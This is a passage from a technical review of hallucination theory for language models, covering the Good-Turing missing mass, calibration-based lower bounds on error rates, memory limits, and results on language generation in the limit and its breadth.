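If no training document gives the schoolteacher's birthday, a model can only guess it or abstain. The calibration theorems estimate how often a model will be in this position from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which anyone with the data can count. The theorems use this share to derive a lower limit on the error rate of a calibrated model.

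### Missing mass

Suppose someone reads ten documents, each giving one person's birthday. One person appears four times, another three times, and three people once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next document gives the birthday of someone not in the first ten. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, which here is 3 out of 10. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

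We can see why this works by setting one of the ten documents aside at random. Its fact is absent from the other nine only if it appears once in the ten, which has a probability of 3/10. An eleventh document should have about the same chance of containing a new fact. The estimate is accurate for any distribution if the sample is large. According to a bound that Kalai and Vempala use, an estimate from a million documents is within 0.006 of the true missing mass with 99% probability. The estimate measures how much is missing but doesn't identify the missing facts.

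### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Some facts follow from rules. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 17 is less than 124,398 without having seen the statement before. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no such rule, such as that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala call any plausible statement of this type a factoid, whether it is true or false. The simplest version of their theorem makes five assumptions:

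- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the model writes without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one factoid.
- The training documents contain no false factoids.
- False factoids outnumber true ones by a factor of at least eˢ, where s is a measure of sparsity.
- Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in a document.

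In this model, a "fact" is any factoid in the support of the document distribution, and every other factoid is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this definition involves no semantic notion of truth. If the documents come from Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say that defining the facts separately would require more notation but would not change the results.

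Calibration here concerns whole statements. Factoids to which the model gives the same probability form a group, and the model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the factoids' average probability in real documents. A model that reproduces the document distribution exactly is calibrated, but so is one that produces every factoid equally often. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the one that gives each factoid the average true probability of its group.

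With probability at least 1 − η, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

where n is the number of documents and the monofact rate is the Good-Turing estimate. The last two terms are usually tiny. With a billion documents, a million false factoids for every true one and η = 0.01, they add up to about 0.0005.

The proof works because a calibrated model must give unseen factoids about the same total probability as they have in real documents, which is called the missing mass. The model has no information about which unseen factoids are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

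No general lower bound on the hallucination rate can be much higher than this one, because Kalai and Vempala describe a program that almost meets it. The program memorises the training data, then outputs a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the monofact rate and a memorised one otherwise. With high probability it is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

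The errors come from calibration, and a low training penalty alone does not force them. Kalai and Vempala show this with a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and its usual text otherwise. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs, yet its average penalty rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document, which is little for a long document.

### Generating valid text and recognising it

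In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove a similar limit with a different argument, which also allows for prompts and abstentions. They compare generating text with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given text is valid, which means it is either true or an abstention.

Suppose there are finitely many plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors, and that the training data contain only valid ones. In the is-it-valid problem, a classifier receives a text and must say which kind it is. Half the time the text is a valid one, drawn as in the training data. Otherwise it is an error, drawn at random with equal probabilities. Any language model can act as this classifier by accepting a text if its own probability for the text is above 1/E. Theorem 1 then states that

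error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ, the calibration gap, is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold of 1/E.

The proof deals separately with the texts on either side of the threshold.

- **Above the threshold:** The classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each has a probability of 1/(2E) in the test, so it adds that much to the misclassification rate. But the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate.
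- **Below the threshold:** The mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Twice their contribution to the misclassification rate is the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The model's output has the same share there, give or take δ. At most V of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid texts account for at most V/E of the model's output below the threshold. The rest is errors.

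The schoolteacher's birthday shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. Used as a classifier, it rejects every date, so it classifies all the errors correctly and the true date incorrectly. If real text always gives the date, the misclassification rate is 1/2. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

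### Why pretraining makes the calibration gap small

Suppose texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. Multiply the model's probabilities for all these texts by a factor s, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. The average training penalty changes by

−0.7 ln s + ln(0.4 + 0.6s)

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so a small increase in s lowers the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the slope always equals δ. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would improve the model, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to approximate this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small δ.

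This is a weak form of calibration because it only compares two totals at one threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. Someone with the training data can estimate δ by counting how many training texts and how many generated texts lie above the threshold.

The argument applies only to pretraining. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues expect this loss of calibration, since a model that no longer hallucinates on arbitrary facts should be poorly calibrated.

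### The theorem on arbitrary facts

Theorem 2 extends the result to many prompts, and Theorem 3 applies it to facts with no pattern. Each prompt has a set of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one, with equal probabilities and independently of every other prompt. Real text gives the correct answer to each prompt with some fixed probability and otherwise abstains. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. Abstentions do not count as answers. With probability at least 99%, every training algorithm produces a model with

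error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2, every prompt asks for a birthday, and there are a billion training examples. The second term is 2/364 = 0.0055. The third is (35 + 124.3)/31,623 = 0.0050. If the calibration gap is zero, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 = 0.1895, or about 19%. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound falls to about 8%. With 100,000, the bound is negative, so the theorem gives no information.

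Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that almost reaches the limit. It memorises every answer in the training data. On the other prompts, it abstains as often as abstentions appear in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the case with a billion examples, its error rate is at most 0.1999.

The proof, in the supplement to the paper, rests on a change in the order of events. Training cannot depend on the correct answer to a prompt that the data never answer. One can therefore imagine that chance picks this answer after training is over. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction *a* of the possible dates for such a prompt. It rejects the correct date with probability 1 − *a* and accepts a random wrong one with probability *a*. Since the test shows it valid and wrong answers equally often, its misclassification rate is

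½(1 − *a*) + ½*a* = ½

whatever *a* is. Twice the total misclassification rate is therefore at least about the probability that real text answers a prompt that the training data left unanswered. This is the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates it.

### Grammar, capitals and references

Most national capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero. The right-hand side of Theorem 3 is then negative, and the theorem allows a model to get every capital right. In practice, models rarely make mistakes about capitals. The same is true of Einstein's birthday. By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites evidence that models answer questions less accurately when the subject is rare in the training data.

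Grammar is an exception for a different reason. Nearly all grammatical sentences are missing from the training data, but they follow rules that a model can learn from other sentences. A classifier can therefore recognise an unseen sentence as grammatical, so the misclassification rate in Theorem 1 can be low. Birthdays follow no such rules, so knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one.

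A model can make errors for other reasons even when the singleton rate is low. Books and articles usually appear in many places, including catalogues, CVs and reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references. Yet Naser's audit found that models often do. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be poor at storing titles. They illustrate the effect of a poor model with trigram models, which choose each word based on the previous two. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", and both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

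Facts that appear only once are probably common. Developers remove duplicate documents from their training data, and in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears once no matter how large the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala mention the minutes of public meetings as a likely source of such facts, and Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries.

### What a decoding scheme can change

The error rate and calibration gap in these theorems are properties of the distribution a system actually samples from. Pretraining may make the gap small for the raw model, but truncation, greedy decoding or a rule for abstaining produces a new distribution with its own gap. The table applies Theorem 1 to three ways of answering the question about the schoolteacher, again assuming that real text always gives the date.

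| Decoding scheme | Chance of a false answer | Calibration gap | Limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from all 365 dates equally | 99.7% | 0 | At least 99.5% |
| Always give one date | 99.7% | 1, or 0 if the guess is right | None |
| Always abstain | 0% | 1 | None |

Greedy decoding and abstention both give up calibration, except when the greedy guess is right, and the theorem sets no limit for either. But only abstention reliably avoids naming a wrong date. If the true date is chosen at random after training, any rule that names a date is wrong 364 times out of 365 on average.

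So calibration's role in the theorem is to stop a model from avoiding guesses; it does not make the guesses wrong. Another theorem in the *Nature* paper confirms this for questions with exactly one valid reply, where abstaining is not an option. Its bound does not include the calibration gap, and a model that cannot recognise the right answer must make errors whether or not it is calibrated.

With a singleton rate of 0.2 and training data that contain no abstentions, about 20% of questions concern unseen facts. A system that answers all of these is wrong on about 20% of all questions. A system that abstains on three-quarters of them is wrong on about 5% and answers 85%. A system that abstains on all of them makes no errors and answers 80%, as long as it can recall every fact in its training data and identify which questions concern unseen facts.

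### Producing statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava ask whether a model that writes without a prompt can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Since the training data contain only facts, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that the reverse nearly always holds.

Suppose there are at most K facts and M unseen statements, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Choose any unseen statement that the model might produce. Its chance of being a fact is at most K/M, so

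P(an innovating model hallucinates) ≥ 1 − K/M

With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this probability is at least 99.9%. The result does not depend on calibration, so the only safe models in this framework never produce new statements.

A second theorem bounds the hallucination rate. With probability at least 1 − η, this rate is at least (1 − K/(ηM)) times the innovation rate, which is the total probability the model gives to unseen statements. In the same example, with η = 0.05, at least 98% of the probability that the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. More training data do not weaken this limit as long as the model keeps innovating. Kalai and Vempala had to assume that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities to get a bound that does not weaken with more data. Das and Srivastava drop this assumption, but their limit is weaker by a factor of K + 1 when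 expressed in terms of missing mass.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. The assumption is reasonable for facts like birthdays and what someone had for lunch, but it fails for arithmetic, where a model can produce true sums that nobody has written down, and for new sentences that restate known facts.

Das and Srivastava also tested the link on simple models that choose each word from the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and counted how many outputs were not in the training data. A human judge and four language models then decided whether each output was a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that was new. The judges were not asked whether anything in the reviews was true, so the experiment measured something closer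 to admissibility than to truth.

### Limited memory

A system that abstains on everything it has not seen must recognise what it has seen. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how much memory this takes. They assume the model has seen every fact and treats every other statement as false, so there is no missing mass. The facts are randomly selected from a much larger set of plausible statements, and the model must accept the facts and reject the rest.

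Let *a* be the share of facts that the model wrongly rejects and *b* the share of non-facts that it wrongly accepts. When facts are a vanishingly small part of the whole set, the memory required per fact is at least

(1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/*b*) + *a* log₂(*a*/(1 − *b*)) bits

If the model must accept every fact, this simplifies to log₂(1/*b*).

| Facts wrongly rejected | Non-facts wrongly accepted | Minimum bits per fact |
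|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4.0 |

Forgetting half of the facts saves a lot of memory. But as *b* approaches zero, the memory needed per fact grows without limit unless the model rejects every fact. This happens only because the theorem lets the set of plausible statements grow forever. By contrast, in a finite set such as the 13-digit numbers, recording exactly which 10,000 are real takes about 31 bits for each real one. Even a low rate of false acceptance can mean many false statements. At 0.1%, the model would accept about ten billion false numbers along with the 10,000 real ones.

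Guo and Li also find the best strategy for a model that gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 and incurs the usual logarithmic penalty for being wrong. With limited memory, it gives every fact the same high confidence. It also gives that confidence to a share *q* of non-facts, and gives the rest a confidence of zero. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact, so a model with two bits per fact gives a quarter of non-facts the same confidence as facts. Any confidence threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these non-facts.

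Real models have billions of parameters, but they need them for language and reasoning as well as facts. Guo and Li cite an experiment on synthetic profiles of people in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on profiles that appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, producing fluent but false profiles. Facts can therefore be hard to recall even when they are not singletons, which may help explain the invented references. Storing facts in a database outside the model removes the memory limit.

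Guo and Li tested their theorem on small transformers trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. Their confidence scores implied about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li gave more weight to accepting true strings, the models missed fewer of them but accepted more false ones. They also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 numbers, either random ones or the ISBNs of real books. In twelve runs, the memory implied by its confidence scores was 14% to 22% above the minimum.

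### Tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, directly tested the relationship Kalai and Vempala described. They took film facts from the IMDb database, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to produce training sets of 10,000 statements with different monofact rates. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it.

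As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the monofact rate because it subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, and miscalibration also rose. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship, but a developer could not determine the hallucination rate from the monofact rate alone. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

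Deliberately making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination. In a bigram model trained on 5,000 statements, counting 312 of them twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases, without changing the monofact rate. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced them more often, so fewer of its outputs concerned facts with little support in the training data.

The same method had mixed results in transformers. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on synthetic biographies. With a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

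The improvement also reduces variety. The researchers measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely, so a model can lower its rate by writing more often about the people whose facts it has learned best. When they instead tested T5-Small on particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the late repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased towards the repeated facts, and that too much repetition could harm its ability to learn general rules.

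*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data can indicate a model's hallucination rate if the model is calibrated well enough. Both the statistics and the calibration are difficult to check for commercial models. Companies rarely release their training data, and measuring calibration over facts requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase each fact, which Kalai and Vempala say may be computationally intractable.

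## Generation in the limit and the cost of avoiding errors

The calibration theorems concern how often a model errs after a given amount of training. Other research concerns whether a system that keeps receiving true examples can stop making errors altogether. The main result is that it can, and most of the later work is about what the system must give up to do so.

### A game with a hidden language

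Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a game between an algorithm and an adversary, an opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. Both know a list of candidate languages, each of which is an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and shows the algorithm its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string without learning whether it is correct. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some step on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared among the examples.

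The list of candidates can be infinite but must be countable, which means one can number the candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm can test whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it is not told which candidate is the target, so it cannot test whether a string belongs to the target.

The game is a variation on one that Mark Gold formulated in 1967, in which the algorithm has to name the target. Gold proved that this is impossible even for simple collections, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections allow it. A collection from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows the difficulty. One candidate is the set of all integers, and the others are half-lines, such as all integers from 0 up or from −1 up.

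The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm must eventually guess "from 0 up", since that may be the target. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If the algorithm never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps to that half-line, and the algorithm fails to identify it. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, but the algorithm has wrongly guessed a half-line infinitely often.

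Generating from the same collection is easy. The algorithm can output any number larger than all the examples so far, because that number belongs to every candidate that fits them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection, including those that have no such simple rule.

### The algorithm applied to sets of multiples

Suppose candidate 1 is the set of positive multiples of 1, candidate 2 is the set of positive multiples of 2, and so on. The adversary shows 12, 18 and 30. Only candidates 1, 2, 3 and 6 contain all three numbers.

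An algorithm that generates from the first candidate that fits, until an example rules it out, may make errors forever. All the examples are members of the target, so they never rule out a candidate that contains the whole target and more. Here the algorithm stays on candidate 1, the set of all positive integers. If the target is the multiples of 6, it may keep generating numbers that aren't multiples of 6.

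Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore favours smaller sets. At step t it considers the first t candidates and drops those that do not fit the examples. A remaining candidate is critical if it is a subset of every earlier remaining candidate. The algorithm picks the last critical candidate and outputs its smallest member that has not yet appeared. If the next three examples are 24, 42 and 48, the algorithm considers the first six candidates at step 6.

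| Candidate | Fits the examples? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Multiples of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Multiples of 3 | Yes | No, because 3 is not a multiple of 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | No, because of 18 | No |
| Multiples of 5 | No, because of 12 | No |
| Multiples of 6 | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm picks the multiples of 6 and outputs 6. This is correct whichever of the four remaining candidates is the target, since every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 1, 2 and 3. At step 3, when it could consider only three candidates, it would have picked the multiples of 2 and output 2, which is an error if the target is the multiples of 3 or 6.

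The general proof follows the same pattern. If an earlier candidate lacks some member of the target, the algorithm drops it once the adversary shows that member. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate that remains contains the whole target, so the target is critical and stays critical. Each critical candidate is a subset of the critical candidates before it, so once the algorithm reaches the target in the list, the last critical candidate it considers is either the target or a subset of it, and everything in that candidate is correct.

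The algorithm never determines whether it has reached this point. It also has to compare infinite sets, which a program may be unable to do. The final version compares only finite portions, which it enlarges as needed.

### Which kinds of breadth are possible

An algorithm that favours smaller sets can end up generating from only a tiny part of the target. Suppose the target is the first candidate, the set of all positive integers. For each n ≥ 2, candidate n consists of the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2ⁿ. The adversary shows the positive integers in order.

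At step n, the examples 1 to n also fit candidate n, so the algorithm picks this much smaller set and outputs its smallest unseen member, which is 2ⁿ. Its outputs (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) are all correct, but only 19 of them are among the first million numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm must lose breadth in this way. The answer depends on the definition of breadth.

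| What the algorithm must cover | Possible without errors in the limit? |
|---|---|
| Every unseen string in the target (exact breadth) | Only if some algorithm can identify the target |
| All but finitely many strings (approximate breadth) | For somewhat more collections, but not for all regular languages |
| A share of the first N strings, for all large N | Always, for a share of up to one half |
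| A share of every long stretch of strings | Depends on the collection |
| A share of the first N strings, each by a deadline | For some collections, no positive share is possible |

Kalavasis and colleagues proved the negative result in the first row for generators whose support is testable, meaning that a program can decide whether the generator might ever produce a given string. Suppose the support of such a generator eventually consists of exactly the target's unseen strings. At step t, another program can combine the support with the examples and find the first candidate that matches this combined set on the first t possible strings. Every wrong candidate differs from the target on some string, so the program eventually chooses the target and keeps choosing it. A generator of this kind with exact breadth would therefore solve Gold's problem, which is impossible for most collections.

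Any system that writes one token at a time meets the condition, because a program can check whether each token in a string has a nonzero probability. A plain language model, whose support includes every string, has full breadth but never excludes errors. If truncation shrinks its support, the theorem implies that the support cannot reliably settle on exactly the right set for a collection where identification is impossible. Constrained decoding avoids this problem because the programmer supplies the rule, so the system does not have to infer it from examples.

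In a follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) dropped the condition on testing the support and showed that exact breadth is possible if and only if identification is. Approximate breadth requires less, but it is still impossible for the collection of all regular languages, which are those a program can recognise by tracking a finite number of states. If the generator's support must also eventually stop changing, approximate breadth becomes as hard as identification.

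Charikar and Pabbaraju use a different definition, which they call exhaustive generation. After some step, the algorithm must be able to run without further examples and make only finitely many errors. Its outputs from then on, together with everything shown or generated before, must cover the target.

The half-lines show why this can fail. While the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, the target may be "from 0 up", so the algorithm must eventually plan outputs that include only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and does the same with each longer half-line. The target is then the set of all integers, but at infinitely many steps the algorithm's planned outputs leave out infinitely many of them.

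Some collections allow exhaustive generation but not exact breadth. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. An algorithm can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which covers the whole target with at most one error. Exact breadth is impossible because no algorithm can tell from a finite number of examples whether a number is missing from the target or has just not appeared yet.

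An algorithm can achieve breadth for every countable collection if it also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as false. A false string can rule out a candidate that is too large, which true strings never do. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The theorem assumes that the negative examples eventually cover every false string, whereas human raters see only a small sample. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same game to study error detection.

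### Covering half of the target

In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei replaced these all-or-nothing definitions with a measure. Put the strings of the target in a fixed order k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of strings that the algorithm ever outputs. The lower density of O is

lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N

If the lower density is 0.3, the algorithm eventually outputs at least about 30% of the first N strings for every large N. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) notes that the order determines which strings count as early or important.

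The original algorithm can have a density of zero, as in the example with the powers of 2. Kleinberg and Wei's first alternative guaranteed a density of one eighth for every countable collection. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) then raised this to one half, the best possible guarantee.

A simple strategy achieves one half in the powers-of-2 example. The algorithm generates from the first sparse candidate that fits. Whenever an example rules that candidate out, the algorithm risks errors for a few steps by outputting the smallest numbers not yet shown or output, then returns to the first sparse candidate that fits. Each risky period is longer than the last. If the target is a sparse set, the examples rule out only finitely many candidates before the algorithm reaches it, so the errors stop. If the target is the set of all positive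 integers, the examples rule out one sparse candidate after another, and the algorithm takes the remaining numbers about as fast as the adversary does.

Kleinberg and Wei's general algorithm is more complicated but also returns to the whole target infinitely often, though it cannot detect when it has done so.

No algorithm can guarantee a density above one half, because it may not repeat the examples and the adversary can always show about half of the strings first. This limit comes from taking turns and would hold even if the algorithm knew the target. If the algorithm produces C outputs per example, the limit is C/(C + 1). *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that the algorithm can reach a density of 1 if it may repeat earlier strings in any fixed share of its outputs, however small.

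Incomplete training data lower the guarantee proportionally. If the adversary shows only part of the target, and that part has lower density α in the target, the best guarantee is α/2.

### Gaps that the average hides

A set with high density can still have large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the example of the positive integers with the stretch from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k removed for every k. Only about 200 of the first million numbers are missing, and the density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If similar texts have nearby positions, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use, a gap could be a whole topic or style that the system never produces.

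Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure local breadth with lower Banach density, the lowest share of strings generated across all long stretches of the target, wherever they occur. The positive result fails by this measure because, for some countable collections, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors must miss almost all the strings in arbitrarily long stretches of the target.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, determine the best possible local density for every target when the strings lie on a line. This density can be any number from 0 to one half, depending on the other candidates in the collection. A single algorithm achieves it for every target.

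The value depends on which candidates the examples can separate. A candidate is recognisable if some finite set of its strings rules out every smaller candidate inside it. Every half-line is recognisable, because its lowest number rules out all shorter half-lines. The set of all integers is not, because any finite set of integers also fits a half-line. The recognisable candidates are removed in a first round, those that become recognisable among the rest are removed in a second, and so on. If the target is removed after finitely many rounds, a local density of one half is possible. Here the half-lines are removed in the first round and the set of all integers in the second, so one half is possible for all of them.

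In two or more dimensions, the stretches become boxes, and a single algorithm may be unable to achieve the best possible coverage for every target. Raising the guaranteed coverage of one possible target can lower that of another, so a designer has to decide which matters more. Long, thin boxes can also reduce the local density to zero, even for an algorithm that is given the target, unless the definition ignores boxes that contain very few of the target's strings for their size.

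### Rare errors that never stop

All these algorithms eventually stop making errors. Strauss and colleagues ask what an algorithm gains if it may make infinitely many errors, as long as their share of the outputs falls to zero. The gain is large when the adversary withholds much of the target. If the adversary shows only 10% of the strings, an algorithm that must stop making errors can guarantee a density of 5%, while one that may keep making rare errors can reach 90%.

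The 90% arises because density counts a string however late it appears. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an algorithm can output the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, true or false, and make safe choices at all other steps. The list causes at most 19 errors in the first million steps. The algorithm eventually outputs every string in the target that the adversary has not shown, along with every false string. However, the hundredth string on the list may not appear until step 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

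*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses lateness by giving each string a deadline based on its rank in the target. Only strings that the algorithm outputs in time count towards its density. For some collections, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero under this rule, however generous the deadlines are.

Suppose candidate j consists of the numbers from 1 to j and all powers of 2, and another candidate is the set of all positive integers. The adversary shows members of candidate 1 until almost all the algorithm's outputs belong to that candidate. It waits until the deadlines for many ordinary numbers have passed, then does the same with candidate 2, and so on. The target turns out to be the set of all positive integers, but nearly all the algorithm's outputs have been powers of 2.

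An algorithm that keeps making rare errors can achieve a density of one half if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, if the string of rank i is due by step i², the algorithm must allow on the order of √t errors in t steps, or about 1,000 errors in a million steps. If the deadlines grow only in proportion to rank, such as 10i, a vanishing error rate is not enough to achieve this density. Some risk is useful even when the aim is to produce true strings, because an algorithm that avoids all risk falls behind the deadlines.

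In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study collections of languages for which no algorithm can stop making errors. These collections must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers all countable ones. Their first example uses a tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the top.

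As soon as the adversary shows one string from a node, the algorithm can safely output the others. Once the adversary has shown them all, the algorithm has to guess which node comes next on the path, and the adversary picks a child that makes the guess wrong. This causes one error per node, but each node contains more strings than the last. The first 100 nodes take 5,050 steps and cause 100 errors, so the error rate is about 2% after 100 nodes and 0.2% after 1,000. The rate tends to zero even though the algorithm makes infinitely many errors.

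Other trees force a fixed error rate. For a rate of 30%, every language on a path contains ten strings from each node. Eight are the same for all languages on that path, and the other two come from a pool of 20 and vary between languages. The adversary shows the eight common strings first. The algorithm can be right for seven steps, while some of the eight remain unseen. On the next three steps it has to guess, and the adversary can make every guess wrong.

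The same construction gives, for every error rate above 0 and up to 1, a collection for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. This creates a strict hierarchy of difficulty. Panigrahi and colleagues extend it to breadth by constructing, for every density from 0 to one half and every such error rate, a collection for which an algorithm can achieve both values but cannot improve on either. At the extreme, if every infinite set of positive integers is a candidate, the adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a correct new number by showing, at each step, a number larger than all those that have appeared so far.

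Because these rates are shares of steps, an algorithm can lower its rate by repeating correct strings more often than false ones. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the hierarchy still holds when algorithms may not repeat strings.

### Two hypotheses and true examples

In the results so far, the number of examples grows without limit. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study a learner that has a fixed number n of random examples, all true, and must choose a model from a given set of hypotheses. Their first theorem shows that the learner can fail even if there are only two hypotheses and one of them never hallucinates.

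In the proof, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One hypothesis produces random numbers from the lower half, and the other does so from the upper half. Chance decides between two worlds:

- In one world, the facts are all the numbers in the lower half and a finite set of scattered points in the upper half.
- In the other, the facts are all the numbers in the upper half and a finite set of scattered points in the lower half.

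In both worlds, half of the examples come from each side. If there are far more scattered points than n², the examples almost certainly contain no repeats, so they look the same in both worlds. With 1,000 examples and 200 million scattered points, the chance of a repeat is below 0.1%. The learner can only guess which hypothesis is right. If it guesses wrong, its model hallucinates 100% of the time, because a random number has zero probability of landing on one of finitely many points.

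More data do not help, because for every sample size n there is a world with enough scattered points. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, however, the adversary must choose the target before presenting any examples, so the algorithm can eventually generate without errors.

The theorem also depends on restricting the learner to two models, neither of which resembles the data. Wu and colleagues note that a model whose distribution is within total variation distance ε of the true examples' distribution hallucinates at a rate of at most ε. A learner that can choose any model could also copy its examples.

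To get both truth and new output, Wu and colleagues restrict the possible sets of facts to a class with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of statements that the class can divide into true and false in every possible way. Half-lines, the sets of all numbers above some threshold, have a VC dimension of 1 because a half-line can include or exclude any single number but can't include 3 and exclude 5. Knowing whether some statements are true therefore gives information about others. Under this restriction, a learner that is free to choose any model can avoid hallucination with high probability and still produce output as varied as its source. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows with the VC dimension.

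A learner that must choose from a fixed set of models can fail even with only two models and two possible sets of facts. Real developers face this restriction to some extent, because a network's design limits the distributions it can represent.

### Membership, truth and finite time

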